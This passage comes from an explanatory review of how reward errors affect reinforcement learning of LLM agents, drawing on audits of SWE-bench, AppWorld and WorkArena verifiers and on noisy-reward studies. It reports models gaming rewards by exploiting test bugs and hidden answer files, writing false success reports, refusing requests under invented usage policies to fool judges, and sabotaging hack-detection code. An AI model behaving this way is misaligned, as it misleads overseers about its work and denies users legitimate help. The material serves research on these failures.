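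    return int(on_friday and same_length and all_free and rest_same)
```

The last comparison covers everything in the database except the review's start and end times. It catches all the bad attempts above except the false message to the user, which isn't in the calendar. But it also rejects some good work, such as when an agent deletes the event and creates an identical one on Friday with a new ID, or when a colleague agrees to move her own appointment. If the calendar records when someone last edited an event, it rejects every attempt.

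Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, borrows two terms from program verification for the two things a verifier must check. The *postcondition* is that the requested change happened, and the *frame condition* is that nothing else changed. The postcondition is usually easier to write because the user's request describes it, while nobody lists everything the agent should leave alone.

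### Tasks built by machine

Writing thousands of such checks by hand is slow, so some developers have models write them. Tencent's *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on an agent that operates desktop software, describes one such pipeline. One model sets up the files and applications in a start state and produces a reference end state, in which the task is complete. A separate model writes the checker from the task's specification, without seeing how the first model reached the end state. The pipeline keeps a task only if

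checker(start state) = 0 and checker(reference end state) = 1

This test removes checkers that look in the wrong file or accept everything, as well as tasks that are already complete at the start. But it covers only two of the many states an agent could leave behind. The first calendar verifier passes because it gives 0 to the original Thursday calendar and 1 to a calendar with the review at 3 p.m. on Friday, yet it would still reward an agent that deleted the dentist appointment while moving the review. The two models may also misunderstand the task in the same way. If both take "Friday" to mean Friday of next week, the checker will accept the reference even though the user meant a different date.

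The rule also affects tasks in which a user asks for something that company policy forbids. The right result may be an unchanged database. The start and end states are then identical, so a check of the database alone cannot score the start state 0 and the end state 1. To include such a task, the developer must check something else, such as the agent's reply or a record of its refusal.

A second stage tests for faults that the first can't reveal. It splits the checker's verdict into a result for each requirement, then runs the checker on new end states. A *hard negative* is a successful end state with a plausible mistake added, such as a missing guest, and the checker should reject it. An *alternative positive* completes the task in a different but legitimate way, perhaps by choosing 4 p.m. instead of 3 p.m., so a checker that rejects it is too strict.

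Attempts by real agents reveal further problems, such as an application that stores a correct result in an unexpected format. The pipeline can repair the checker, the set-up, the reference state or an ambiguous instruction. After each repair it repeats all the earlier tests, and it undoes changes that fix one fault but make the checker worse in other ways. Only tasks with evidence from both kinds of probe enter training. This is a much better test than two states alone, but it can still miss mistakes that neither the probes nor the agents produce.

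The finished 27-billion-parameter agent completed 77.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a desktop benchmark. Its training combined imitation with reinforcement learning, so this figure doesn't measure what the automatically built rewards contributed.

### Scores that measure something else

OpenEnv's maintainers recommend deciding which actions are valid, what the agent can see and what counts as completion before choosing a reward. They also inspect outputs during training instead of relying on the reward curve. In one of their environments, a model draws a pelican and a bicycle as vector graphics. The environment's structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the pelican. Adding a judge that scored the picture didn't help in the reported run, because the scores gave the model too little to learn from.

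A sound check can also return a wrong reward when the software around it breaks. In a project that trained a model to paint watercolours with code, attempts scored 0 when the image took too long to render or the scorer was unavailable. If one of the three successes in the earlier group of eight attempts times out and scores 0, its advantage drops from +1.29 to −0.58, and training makes that good attempt less likely. The project's developer, Sergio Paniego, changed the program to return no score in these cases and left the affected attempts out of the group.

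### Training on environment rewards alone

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) gave an early demonstration on realistic tasks in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as payment and music services. The agent writes code that calls the apps, and a program then checks the databases. Their method, LOOP, compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task. If three of eight attempts succeed, each success scores 1 − 2/7 = +0.71 and each failure scores 0 − 3/7 = −0.43. The trained agent beat one based on OpenAI's larger o1 model by nine percentage points. It learned to read the apps' documentation more often and make fewer unfounded assumptions, although neither habit was directly rewarded.

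*RAGEN* (2025) trained small models on simple multi-step games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In many runs, the models settled into repetitive reasoning and their performance collapsed. Rewards for repeated attempts at the same task became less varied before the average reward fell, so a drop in variation can serve as an early warning. Training was more stable when it concentrated on the tasks with the most varied results.

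Rewards can also lack variety because the check is too easy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain access-control decisions, with a reward that checked only whether it named the right decision. The model already did so almost every time, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal. Its explanations still had room to improve, since a reward that checked the stated reasons raised their quality score from 0.73 to 0.87.

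In one of the 507 test tasks in ThinkingBox, a benchmark of longer tasks, a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to another room type, which requires a manager's approval. Kundu and Milletari report in *ThinkingBox* (2026) that the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20. The table shows the results for the whole benchmark, including figures from PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean write-up of the release.

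| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once in 20 | 453 | 446 |

Training made the model more consistent on tasks it could sometimes do, but didn't increase the number of tasks it could do at all. That fits how the developers chose the training tasks. They ran the original model several times on each candidate task and kept 187 that it passed on some runs and failed on others. GRPO learns from tasks with mixed results like these, but they include few examples of work beyond the model's ability.

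For comparison, Li and colleagues report an average of 66.5% for Claude Opus 5, so training closed about three fifths of the gap between the small model and one of the strongest models they tested. It's less clear how far the gain extends, because Microsoft's post calls the benchmark different in kind from the training tasks, but PyTorchKR found that the code's documentation describes new tasks from the same business areas.

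### Wrong work accepted

The first version of *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) gave a figure of 28.5% that later versions correct. People often use the figure as evidence that coding rewards are unreliable. Arunkumar and colleagues cite it as the share of tasks that accept an incorrect patch in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected for quality.

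Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong patches for 49 tasks and ran each task's tests on them. In 14 tasks, at least one patch passed. Rajan later ran the passing patches and the real fixes to compare them, and found that in three of the 14 tasks the passing patches were the real fix. A wrong patch therefore passed in 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The rate falls to 8.2% if a patch counts as wrong only when it behaves differently from the real fix on an input that the bug report mentions.

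The rate is higher with a stronger attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which saw 30 lines of the real fix, got a differing patch past the tests in 28 of the 49 tasks in one run. Without those lines, its rate was 32.0%. Nobody read these patches, so some may be valid alternatives. The 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so none of these figures is an estimate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole.

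A task that *can* accept a wrong patch may rarely do so, so the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong matters more for training. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated this share for 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. They added tests for parts of the code that the original tests missed, and tests designed to catch plausible wrong patches. About a fifth of the patches that had passed now failed, and the top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Rajan found much lower shares of wrong patches among rewarded attempts in public training data and leaderboards.

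| Audit | What it counted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that accept a wrong patch | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
| Rajan, SWE-bench Pro V2 | Tasks that accept a wrong patch | 23 of 100 (23%) |
| Rajan, Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Command-line tasks that accept wrong work | 2 of 62 (3.2%) |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Accepted patches that fail stronger tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |
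| Rajan, SWE-smith training data | Rewarded patches that are wrong | 324 of 5,016 (6.5%) |
| Rajan, Open-SWE-Traces training data | Rewarded patches that are wrong | 9 of 384 (2.3%) |
| Rajan, DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard | Accepted patches that are wrong | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |

Much of the spread may come from audits defining "wrong" differently. Of the 1,344 accepted DeepSWE patches, 542 (40%) gave a different result from the reference on at least one stated requirement. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12. *TestJack* (2026), another audit of the same benchmark, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts, although it used different models and attempts. Rajan's counts are lower bounds that rest on models' verdicts. A true rate of several per cent seems plausible for recent coding data, but the evidence doesn't settle it.

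### Right work rejected

Stronger tests can also be wrong. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 where their new tests depended on particular behaviour of the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests, but some of the 2,184 rejected patches may still be valid solutions that differ from the reference.

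The original tests have the same fault. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks on which its models gave inconsistent results, with at least six reviews per task. In February 2026, it reported that 59.4% of these tasks (about 82) had flawed tests. OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to have problems, so this rate is too high for the full set. But even if the other 362 tasks all had sound tests, 16% of the benchmark's tasks would have flawed ones.

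Web and desktop checks also reject correct work. Abrich cites an audit by Dong and colleagues (2026), which sampled 150 "fail" verdicts from five benchmarks, including WebArena and WorkArena, and found 15.3% of them wrong. This is compatible with the result from *AgentRewardBench*, where verifiers accepted only 55.9% of true successes. If 30 of 100 attempts truly succeed, a verifier that accepts 55.9% of those and no failures would reject about 13 successes and 70 failures, so about 16% of its "fail" verdicts would be wrong.

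### Extra changes

Web and tool benchmarks also count some failures as successes. The 2025 paper introducing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of criteria for auditing such benchmarks, reports that some tasks in the customer-service simulation τ-bench counted an empty response as a success. This can happen when the correct outcome is an unchanged database and the benchmark checks nothing else.

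Abrich tested the verifiers in AppWorld and WorkArena, a set of office tasks in the business software ServiceNow, by adding errors to correct attempts. The verifiers rejected 252 of the 261 attempts with missing or wrong work. In the other nine, the error was harmless because the omitted field already had the right value by default.

The verifiers sometimes missed unrequested changes, however. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. When Abrich repeated the last request, one coworker received it twice, but the attempt still passed because the verifier matched requests to people without counting the requests. Repeating the last action also went undetected in a task that adds songs to a queue. Repetition changed the data in five of 16 task templates, and the verifier missed the change in two of those five.

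WorkArena guards against unrequested changes with a script on the web page that sets a flag if the agent edits a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag before the verifier reads it. When the verifier ran only after submission, all 36 attempts that edited an extra field passed. Running it after every action caught most types of edit, but not a text field that the agent filled in just before submitting.

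Abrich chose these errors after reading the verifiers' code, so the results don't show how often agents make them. In AppWorld's published test runs, 29 of the 249 attempts that created a payment request sent the same one twice, but all 29 failed anyway. Both verifiers checked the postcondition well but were unreliable on the frame condition, which suggests that the frame condition is the better place to look for verifier errors. Adding one line per AppWorld template to count the new requests or songs led to all the duplicates being rejected and every correct attempt being accepted.

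### What a verifier costs

Most repairs take more than one line. Rajan puts the repair of SWE-bench Pro at 404 hours, or about 38 minutes for each of the 642 tasks in the new version. Even after the repair, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got wrong patches accepted in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. OSReward's annotators and reviewers spent about 47 minutes on each trajectory. But a verifier can score every later attempt at its task with almost no extra work, while a label covers only one attempt.

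Models can do some of the work of repairing weak test suites if a program checks the results. When Rajan had a model write new tests for such suites, 65 of the 105 tests failed on the correct solution. A judge that read the new tests reported that seven of eight faulty tasks were fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one fix. With stricter checks, a later version of the pipeline produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

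Running the attempts also costs money. If each attempt occupied a virtual machine for ten minutes, the small training run of 51,200 attempts described earlier would take about 8,500 machine-hours, or 33 hours on 256 machines. Each attempt needs its own clean copy of the environment, because if two attempts share a database, one agent's changes can alter the other's reward. *UI-Mate* uses a custom-built cloud system to create and discard virtual machines for this purpose. Resetting commercial software can be awkward even on a small scale. For example, 27 of Abrich's planned comparisons failed because WorkArena gave each hardware item a new serial number.

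The effort of setting up tasks and writing checks influences which tasks developers build. *UI-Mate* notes that automated pipelines tend to accumulate short tasks in a single application, because they are easy to set up, while long tasks across several applications remain scarce. He et al. removed topics that didn't suit rule-based checks before generating any puzzles. In one afternoon, a developer of the calendar environment can write many variations on finding a free slot. It is much harder to write a check for whether the agent postponed the right meeting when two important ones clash, so that task may never enter the training set.

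## How much reward error can training absorb?

Judges accept some failed attempts, and verifiers reject some good ones. Training can tolerate many such errors if they are random, but far fewer if the policy can learn to cause them.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a pass-or-fail reward accepts correct work with probability a and wrong work with probability b, regardless of what the work looks like. A policy that succeeds with probability p then earns, on average,

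expected reward = a × p + b × (1 − p) = b + (a − b) × p

Suppose the average reward is 0.9 for a successful attempt (a) and 0.2 for a failed one (b). A policy that succeeds 30% of the time then earns an average of 0.41, and one that succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.62. The better policy leads by 0.21, compared with 0.30 under a perfect reward.

Training follows the slope of the expected reward, so the constant b drops out. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reward that is the same for every action contributes nothing to the average update, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. The average update is then a − b times the one a perfect reward would produce, so random error shrinks it but doesn't reverse it as long as a is larger than b.

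*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when a − b was positive and fell when it was negative.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a large group this is √(q × (1 − q)), where q is the expected reward. Rad and colleagues show that correct attempts then get an average advantage higher than that of wrong attempts by

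(a − b) / √(q × (1 − q))

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards can't change the sign of the gap in average advantage between successes and failures, but it does affect how much reward errors shrink that gap. Suppose 90% of successes (a = 0.9) and 20% of failures (b = 0.2) are rewarded. For a policy that succeeds half the time, these errors reduce the gap from 2.00 to 1.41, a loss of 30%. At a success rate of 10%, they reduce it from 3.33 to 1.58, a loss of 53%, because false successes remove much of the large advantage that a rare success would otherwise get.

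Rejecting correct work slows improvement late in training. In the same analysis, the remaining failure rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, if the reward never rejects correct work, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does.

On the hard set that Sun and colleagues built for OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8, the best judge, accepted 69.8% of the successes and 30.3% of the failures, so a − b was about 0.40. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 98.8% and 98.5%, so its a − b was 0.003. On the full set, a − b was 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.46 for Qwen3-VL-30B.

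Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts as hard to judge as these. The gap in advantage is 2.18 with a perfect reward, 0.80 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.025 with Qwen3-VL-30B. The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of the gap, so training would need about 7 times as many attempts with Claude Opus 4.8 as with a perfect reward, and more than 7,000 times as many with Qwen3-VL-30B. Even the second estimate may be too low, because the hard set has only 86 successes and 198 failures, too few to distinguish Qwen3-VL-30B's 0.003 from zero or a small negative number.

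A developer who knows a and b can replace each reward r with (r − b) / (a − b), which averages 1 for correct work and 0 for wrong work. But this shifts and scales every reward in the same way, so GRPO's normalisation cancels it. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction works like a higher learning rate. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small labelled sample and requires a to be larger than b. On programming problems, its correction raised one small model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

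### Errors that depend on behaviour

All of this assumes that b is the same for every kind of wrong work. Suppose a and b are still 0.9 and 0.2 for honest work, which succeeds 60% of the time and gets an average reward of 0.62. Suppose the agent also sometimes does nothing and writes a confident report of success, which the judge accepts 95% of the time, for an average reward of 0.95. Honest work would average only 0.90 even if it never failed, so false reports would get more reward however good the agent became at the task.

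If the agent writes the false report in one out of 20 attempts, the average reward is 0.64. The false report scores 0.31 above that average and honest work scores 0.02 below it, so training makes the false report more common.

An audit before training would probably miss the problem. The judge then accepts 90% of correct work (a) and 29% of all failures (b), so a − b is 0.61, which looks acceptable. During training, the policy's honest failures give way to false reports, which the judge usually accepts. As a result, b climbs towards 0.95 and a − b falls towards −0.05, even though the judge hasn't changed.

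### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Three studies seem to reach incompatible conclusions about how much reward error training can absorb. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that training copes well with moderate reward noise. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that noise leaves a gap that more compute can't close. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) finds that some errors ruin training entirely.

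Plesner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a group of attempts with a fixed probability (the noise rate). The average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one point at noise rates up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a loss of more than one point is quite possible.

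Inverting a whole group is a mild form of noise. It turns each advantage into its negative, so at a rate of 20% the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one. When noise was instead applied to attempts separately, some of them exchanged ranks within their group. At a 10% noise rate, the best score was 0.891 with whole-group inversions, 0.864 when noise inverted all the results of single attempts, and 0.854 when it inverted single test results, compared with 0.900 for the clean runs. The single-attempt and single-test settings had only two runs each, so the exact differences are uncertain.

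Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school word problems. They flipped the rewards of correct and wrong answers separately, at rates from 0% to 50%, and made 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem. They ran each setting once. Accuracy fell as noise rose, and extra attempts helped less and less.

These results are closer to those of Plesner and colleagues than the conclusions suggest. The curve fitted to the larger model's results predicts a loss of only 1.4 points when both error rates are 30%, but 18 points at 40% and 42 points at 50%, where a − b is zero. In both studies, training tolerates symmetric noise of up to about 30%, but results get much worse beyond that. More attempts per problem sometimes made up for noise, as when the larger model did better with 30% noise and 64 attempts than with no noise and four attempts. The persistent gap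 doesn't refute Rad and colleagues' theory, which concerns where training ends up, because these runs lasted only a single pass through the data.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that rejecting correct answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones, but their fitted curves don't support this. For the larger model, the two kinds of error have almost the same predicted effect. For the smaller one, the predicted loss is 6 points when 30% of wrong answers are accepted and 2 points when 30% of correct answers are rejected. The experiments of Plesner and colleagues can't settle the question, because swapping the two error rates in their whole-group design doesn't change the distribution of advantages.

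Egashira and colleagues tested both random verifier errors and errors that depended on what the model wrote. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals. With a correct verifier, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors only delayed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers written in a common format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Rejecting every answer in English caused a longer delay, but the models still learned. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the other model learned to fool the language detector.

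Accepting wrong answers was far more harmful. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right number. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all attempts got the same reward and learning stalled. Another verifier accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it, kept doing mostly correct arithmetic and stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

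The two words had different effects because the model's answers paired them with different habits. Egashira and colleagues measured whether answers containing a given phrase scored above or below average under the true reward. Rewarding a common phrase usually caused a collapse if the phrase tended to appear in bad answers, and a plateau if it tended to appear in good ones. The verifier's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how training would go. When the researchers halved the range of wrong numbers it accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer errors at the start but training went worse.

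| Study | What the errors depended on | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Chance, mostly one draw per group | Small losses up to 30% noise |
| Mitsuhashi and colleagues | Chance, one draw per attempt | Lower accuracy after one pass, with a steep fall near 50% noise |
| Egashira and colleagues | Chance in some runs, the answer's content in others | Delay, plateau or collapse |

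An experiment by Plesner and colleagues is consistent with the last row. They replaced the unit tests with a judge, a model that read the code and predicted the results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked early at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, so the harm probably came from wrong work that the smaller judge accepted.

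The errors in ordinary test suites seem to fall between random noise and a planted loophole. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that training on weak suites didn't make false successes more common. But close to half of the reward that the suites gave wrongly went to solutions with real bugs, and these were concentrated in tasks that the researchers could identify in advance.

Using a correct verifier occasionally can help. When Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. The collapsing run needed it every second step. The models usually kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

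### Training with an exact answer key

Arunkumar and colleagues built a task with an exact measure of each attempt's true quality, which most research on reward hacking lacks. Their model explains access-control decisions. A list of rules allows or blocks each request based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check all of them and find every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that fixes the decision and contains no unnecessary ones.

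The true reward combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the features cited in the explanation that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is how much of one such reason the explanation covers. If three features determine the decision and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features, including those three, recall is still 1 but precision is 3/8, and the combined score is 0.55. The reward also deducts points for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision.

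The researchers then made seven kinds of flawed verifier. One checked only the decision. A *sufficiency* verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and a recall-only verifier did not measure precision. The other four misread some of the cited features at random, merged similar features, used a rule set with one rule missing, or used a language model to identify the cited features.

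Before training, they audited each verifier on explanations of known quality. *Selection error* is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which had a true score of 0.731, for 150 steps against each verifier. The table shows the model's true score after training on 96 cases from rule lists it had not seen. Entries with two numbers are from two runs. The judge's selection error comes from a separate audit on the training rules.

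| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% of features misread | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Language model judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| 15% of features misread | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
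| 30% of features misread | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Decision only | 0.50 | 0.714 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the model learned to cite nearly every feature. Its explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the change. The recall-only verifier had the same weakness, and its score ended at 0.974, while the true score was 0.692.

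The decision-only verifier failed differently, by giving almost no learning signal. The model's true score drifted slightly below its starting point while its reward stayed at 1.

Verifiers that gave wrong scores but ranked explanations nearly correctly did little harm. A verifier that was missing a rule gave scores much lower than the true ones, yet the model improved about as much as with the exact reward. GRPO-style training is unaffected by a verifier that lowers every score in a group by the same amount.

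These results also show that quoting a noise rate can mislead without saying what the rate applies to. Misreading 15% of the features affects 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%, of explanations, so it adds much more noise than a 15% chance of inverting a group's results. The optimiser matters too, since an earlier version of the 15% run, which didn't limit the size of updates, collapsed to a true score of 0.083.

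Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true score lost relative to training on the exact reward, as

damage ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps with any learning signal

The slope was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them. With a selection error of 0.2 and a signal in half the steps, the predicted loss is 0.18 for an overrating verifier and 0.08 for an underrating one. The researchers fitted the formula behind these predictions after the first set of runs, and it underestimated the damage in the decision-only run by about half.

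The researchers did not reproduce the slopes when they repeated the work with different software and a second model. Damage from the sufficiency verifier was positive in all ten new runs, and clearly so in seven, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Changes to the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training didn't explain the difference. Overrating again did more harm than underrating, but how much more was very uncertain.

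The study is also small, and its task differs from most agent work. No model had more than 4 billion parameters, several verifiers had only one run in the original set, and the model wrote one explanation instead of acting over many steps. The audit is the idea that transfers best to other work. It requires no training, only some examples whose true ranking the developer knows. A developer of the calendar agent could write a few good and bad attempts, including one that removes the busiest guests, and check which ones the verifier scores higher.

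A single average score can hide a hack that is obvious from precision alone. In a test on 14 real public rule sets, the model trained on the sufficiency verifier still cited nearly every feature, but it had the highest combined score of all the models because citing everything scores well on those rules.

### Exploiting learned rewards

Overoptimisation of reward models is an older finding. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As a policy trained against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gain in true score roughly followed

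gain = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With α at 1 and β at 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is 12.2. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early: it kept the policy from going too far but didn't improve the true score at a given distance.

Judges that reason before scoring appear to avoid this decline, but the improvement is not always real. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the scores of the open model gpt-oss-120b as the truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges showed the familiar rise and fall in gpt-oss-120b scores, while policies trained against reasoning judges scored very well with both their training judge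 and gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers read the answers and found that the trained models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This fooled both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b. It also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stronger second judge is therefore not a safe check on the first, because the same text may fool both. These were chat tasks, but an agent's closing message could fool a judge in similar ways.

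Some of this exploitation is predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers predicted which such pattern training would exploit first from its *exposure*:

exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it × attempts per step

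Training used 256 attempts per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of attempts and wrongly passes the judge 60% of the time produces about three false successes per step. Another that appears in 0.5% of attempts and wrongly passes 90% of the time produces about one. Training should therefore favor the first pattern, even though the judge is more likely to pass the second when it appears.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Greater accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent exploitation. The more accurate of two related judges was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the other in one of three.

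Exposure describes the start of training, so it doesn't predict what happens later. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, another that the judge accepts even more often can replace it. The test was also artificial, because Lyu and colleagues added these patterns to the policy's earlier training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced them by itself (19 times in about 175,000 answers), and without that step, no exploitation appeared in 300 training steps.

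### Exploiting environment rewards

Persuasive writing won't make a test suite pass, but an agent may be able to edit the tests, read the answer or exploit a bug. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this by planting shortcuts in text games and recording when a model used one. Each game came with a small file system that contained, depending on the game, a hidden solution, source code with an exploitable bug, or files that let a player read or change the opponent's instructions.

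Across 21 games, 12 models used a shortcut in an average of 17.2% of trajectories. The rate was 34.8% for bugs, 12.7% for hidden solutions and 3.8% for changing the opponent's instructions. By model, it ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Explicitly forbidding shortcuts reduced their use but didn't eliminate it. Models that kept their memory between games often needed several games to find a shortcut, and then almost always used it again.

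These figures come from finished models and don't show what training on such games would produce. They may also overstate how often models hack intentionally, because opening the file with the hidden solution counts as a hack even if the model was only looking around. Newer models may behave differently. But the models repeat a shortcut once they have found it, which resembles what a training algorithm would reinforce.

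Both kinds of reward are most likely to be exploited on hard tasks. Roth and colleagues found that models used shortcuts more often as the games got harder. Lyu and colleagues observed exploitation only on problems that the original policy had solved just once or twice in eight tries. When honest successes are rare, a false success is more likely to be the only success and so receive a large advantage.

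Learned judges and environment rewards differ in how exploits spread and how developers can fix them. A phrase that fools a judge may work on every task the judge scores, whereas a hidden answer file helps only on tasks that have one. But a flaw in a shared test harness can spread just as widely, and exploiting it earns the reward every time because the program scores the same result the same way. Developers can repair the harness code, but if they block one phrase that fools a judge, another may still work. Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern in four training runs and correctly predicted in three of them which other pattern the model would exploit first.

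### When hacking affects other behaviour

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, through extra training documents or its prompt, then trained it on real coding environments they knew were vulnerable. One hack ended the test program early with a code that signals success, so the tests never ran.

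At about the time the model learned to hack its reward, it also began to misbehave in other ways that training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but the misbehavior persisted in agent tasks.

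Three remedies worked. The first was preventing the hacking by repairing the environments or penalising hacks. The second was adding more varied situations to safety training, including agent tasks. The third, *inoculation prompting*, was telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in over 99% of cases, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. A likely explanation is that a model that hacks against its instructions learns to associate hacking with being a bad actor, and permission weakens that association.

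Inoculation prompting leaves the reward error in place, so the model still learns to end the test program early instead of fixing the code. Anthropic therefore treats the method as a backstop for hacks that escape other defences. The experiment made hacking unusually likely by describing the hacks in advance and choosing vulnerable environments. It shows that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

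## What happens when agents are trained on each kind of reward?

Most experiments on reward error have used problems that a model answers in a single response. The clearest test for multi-step agents is to train the same model on the same tasks several times, changing only the reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui et al., 2025) did this for software repair. Its agent reads a bug report, explores the repository and edits the code, taking up to 100 steps.

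### A reward model trained on test results

The reward model reads a whole trajectory and the final patch, then answers YES or NO to the question of whether the agent resolved the request. The score is

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

The labels, which record whether each attempt succeeded, came from the task's tests rather than from people. Coding agents based on Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 made over 400,000 attempts at tasks from four public collections, and about 100,000 of these were usable. The team dropped tasks that no agent had solved, because they often had unfair tests or vague instructions.

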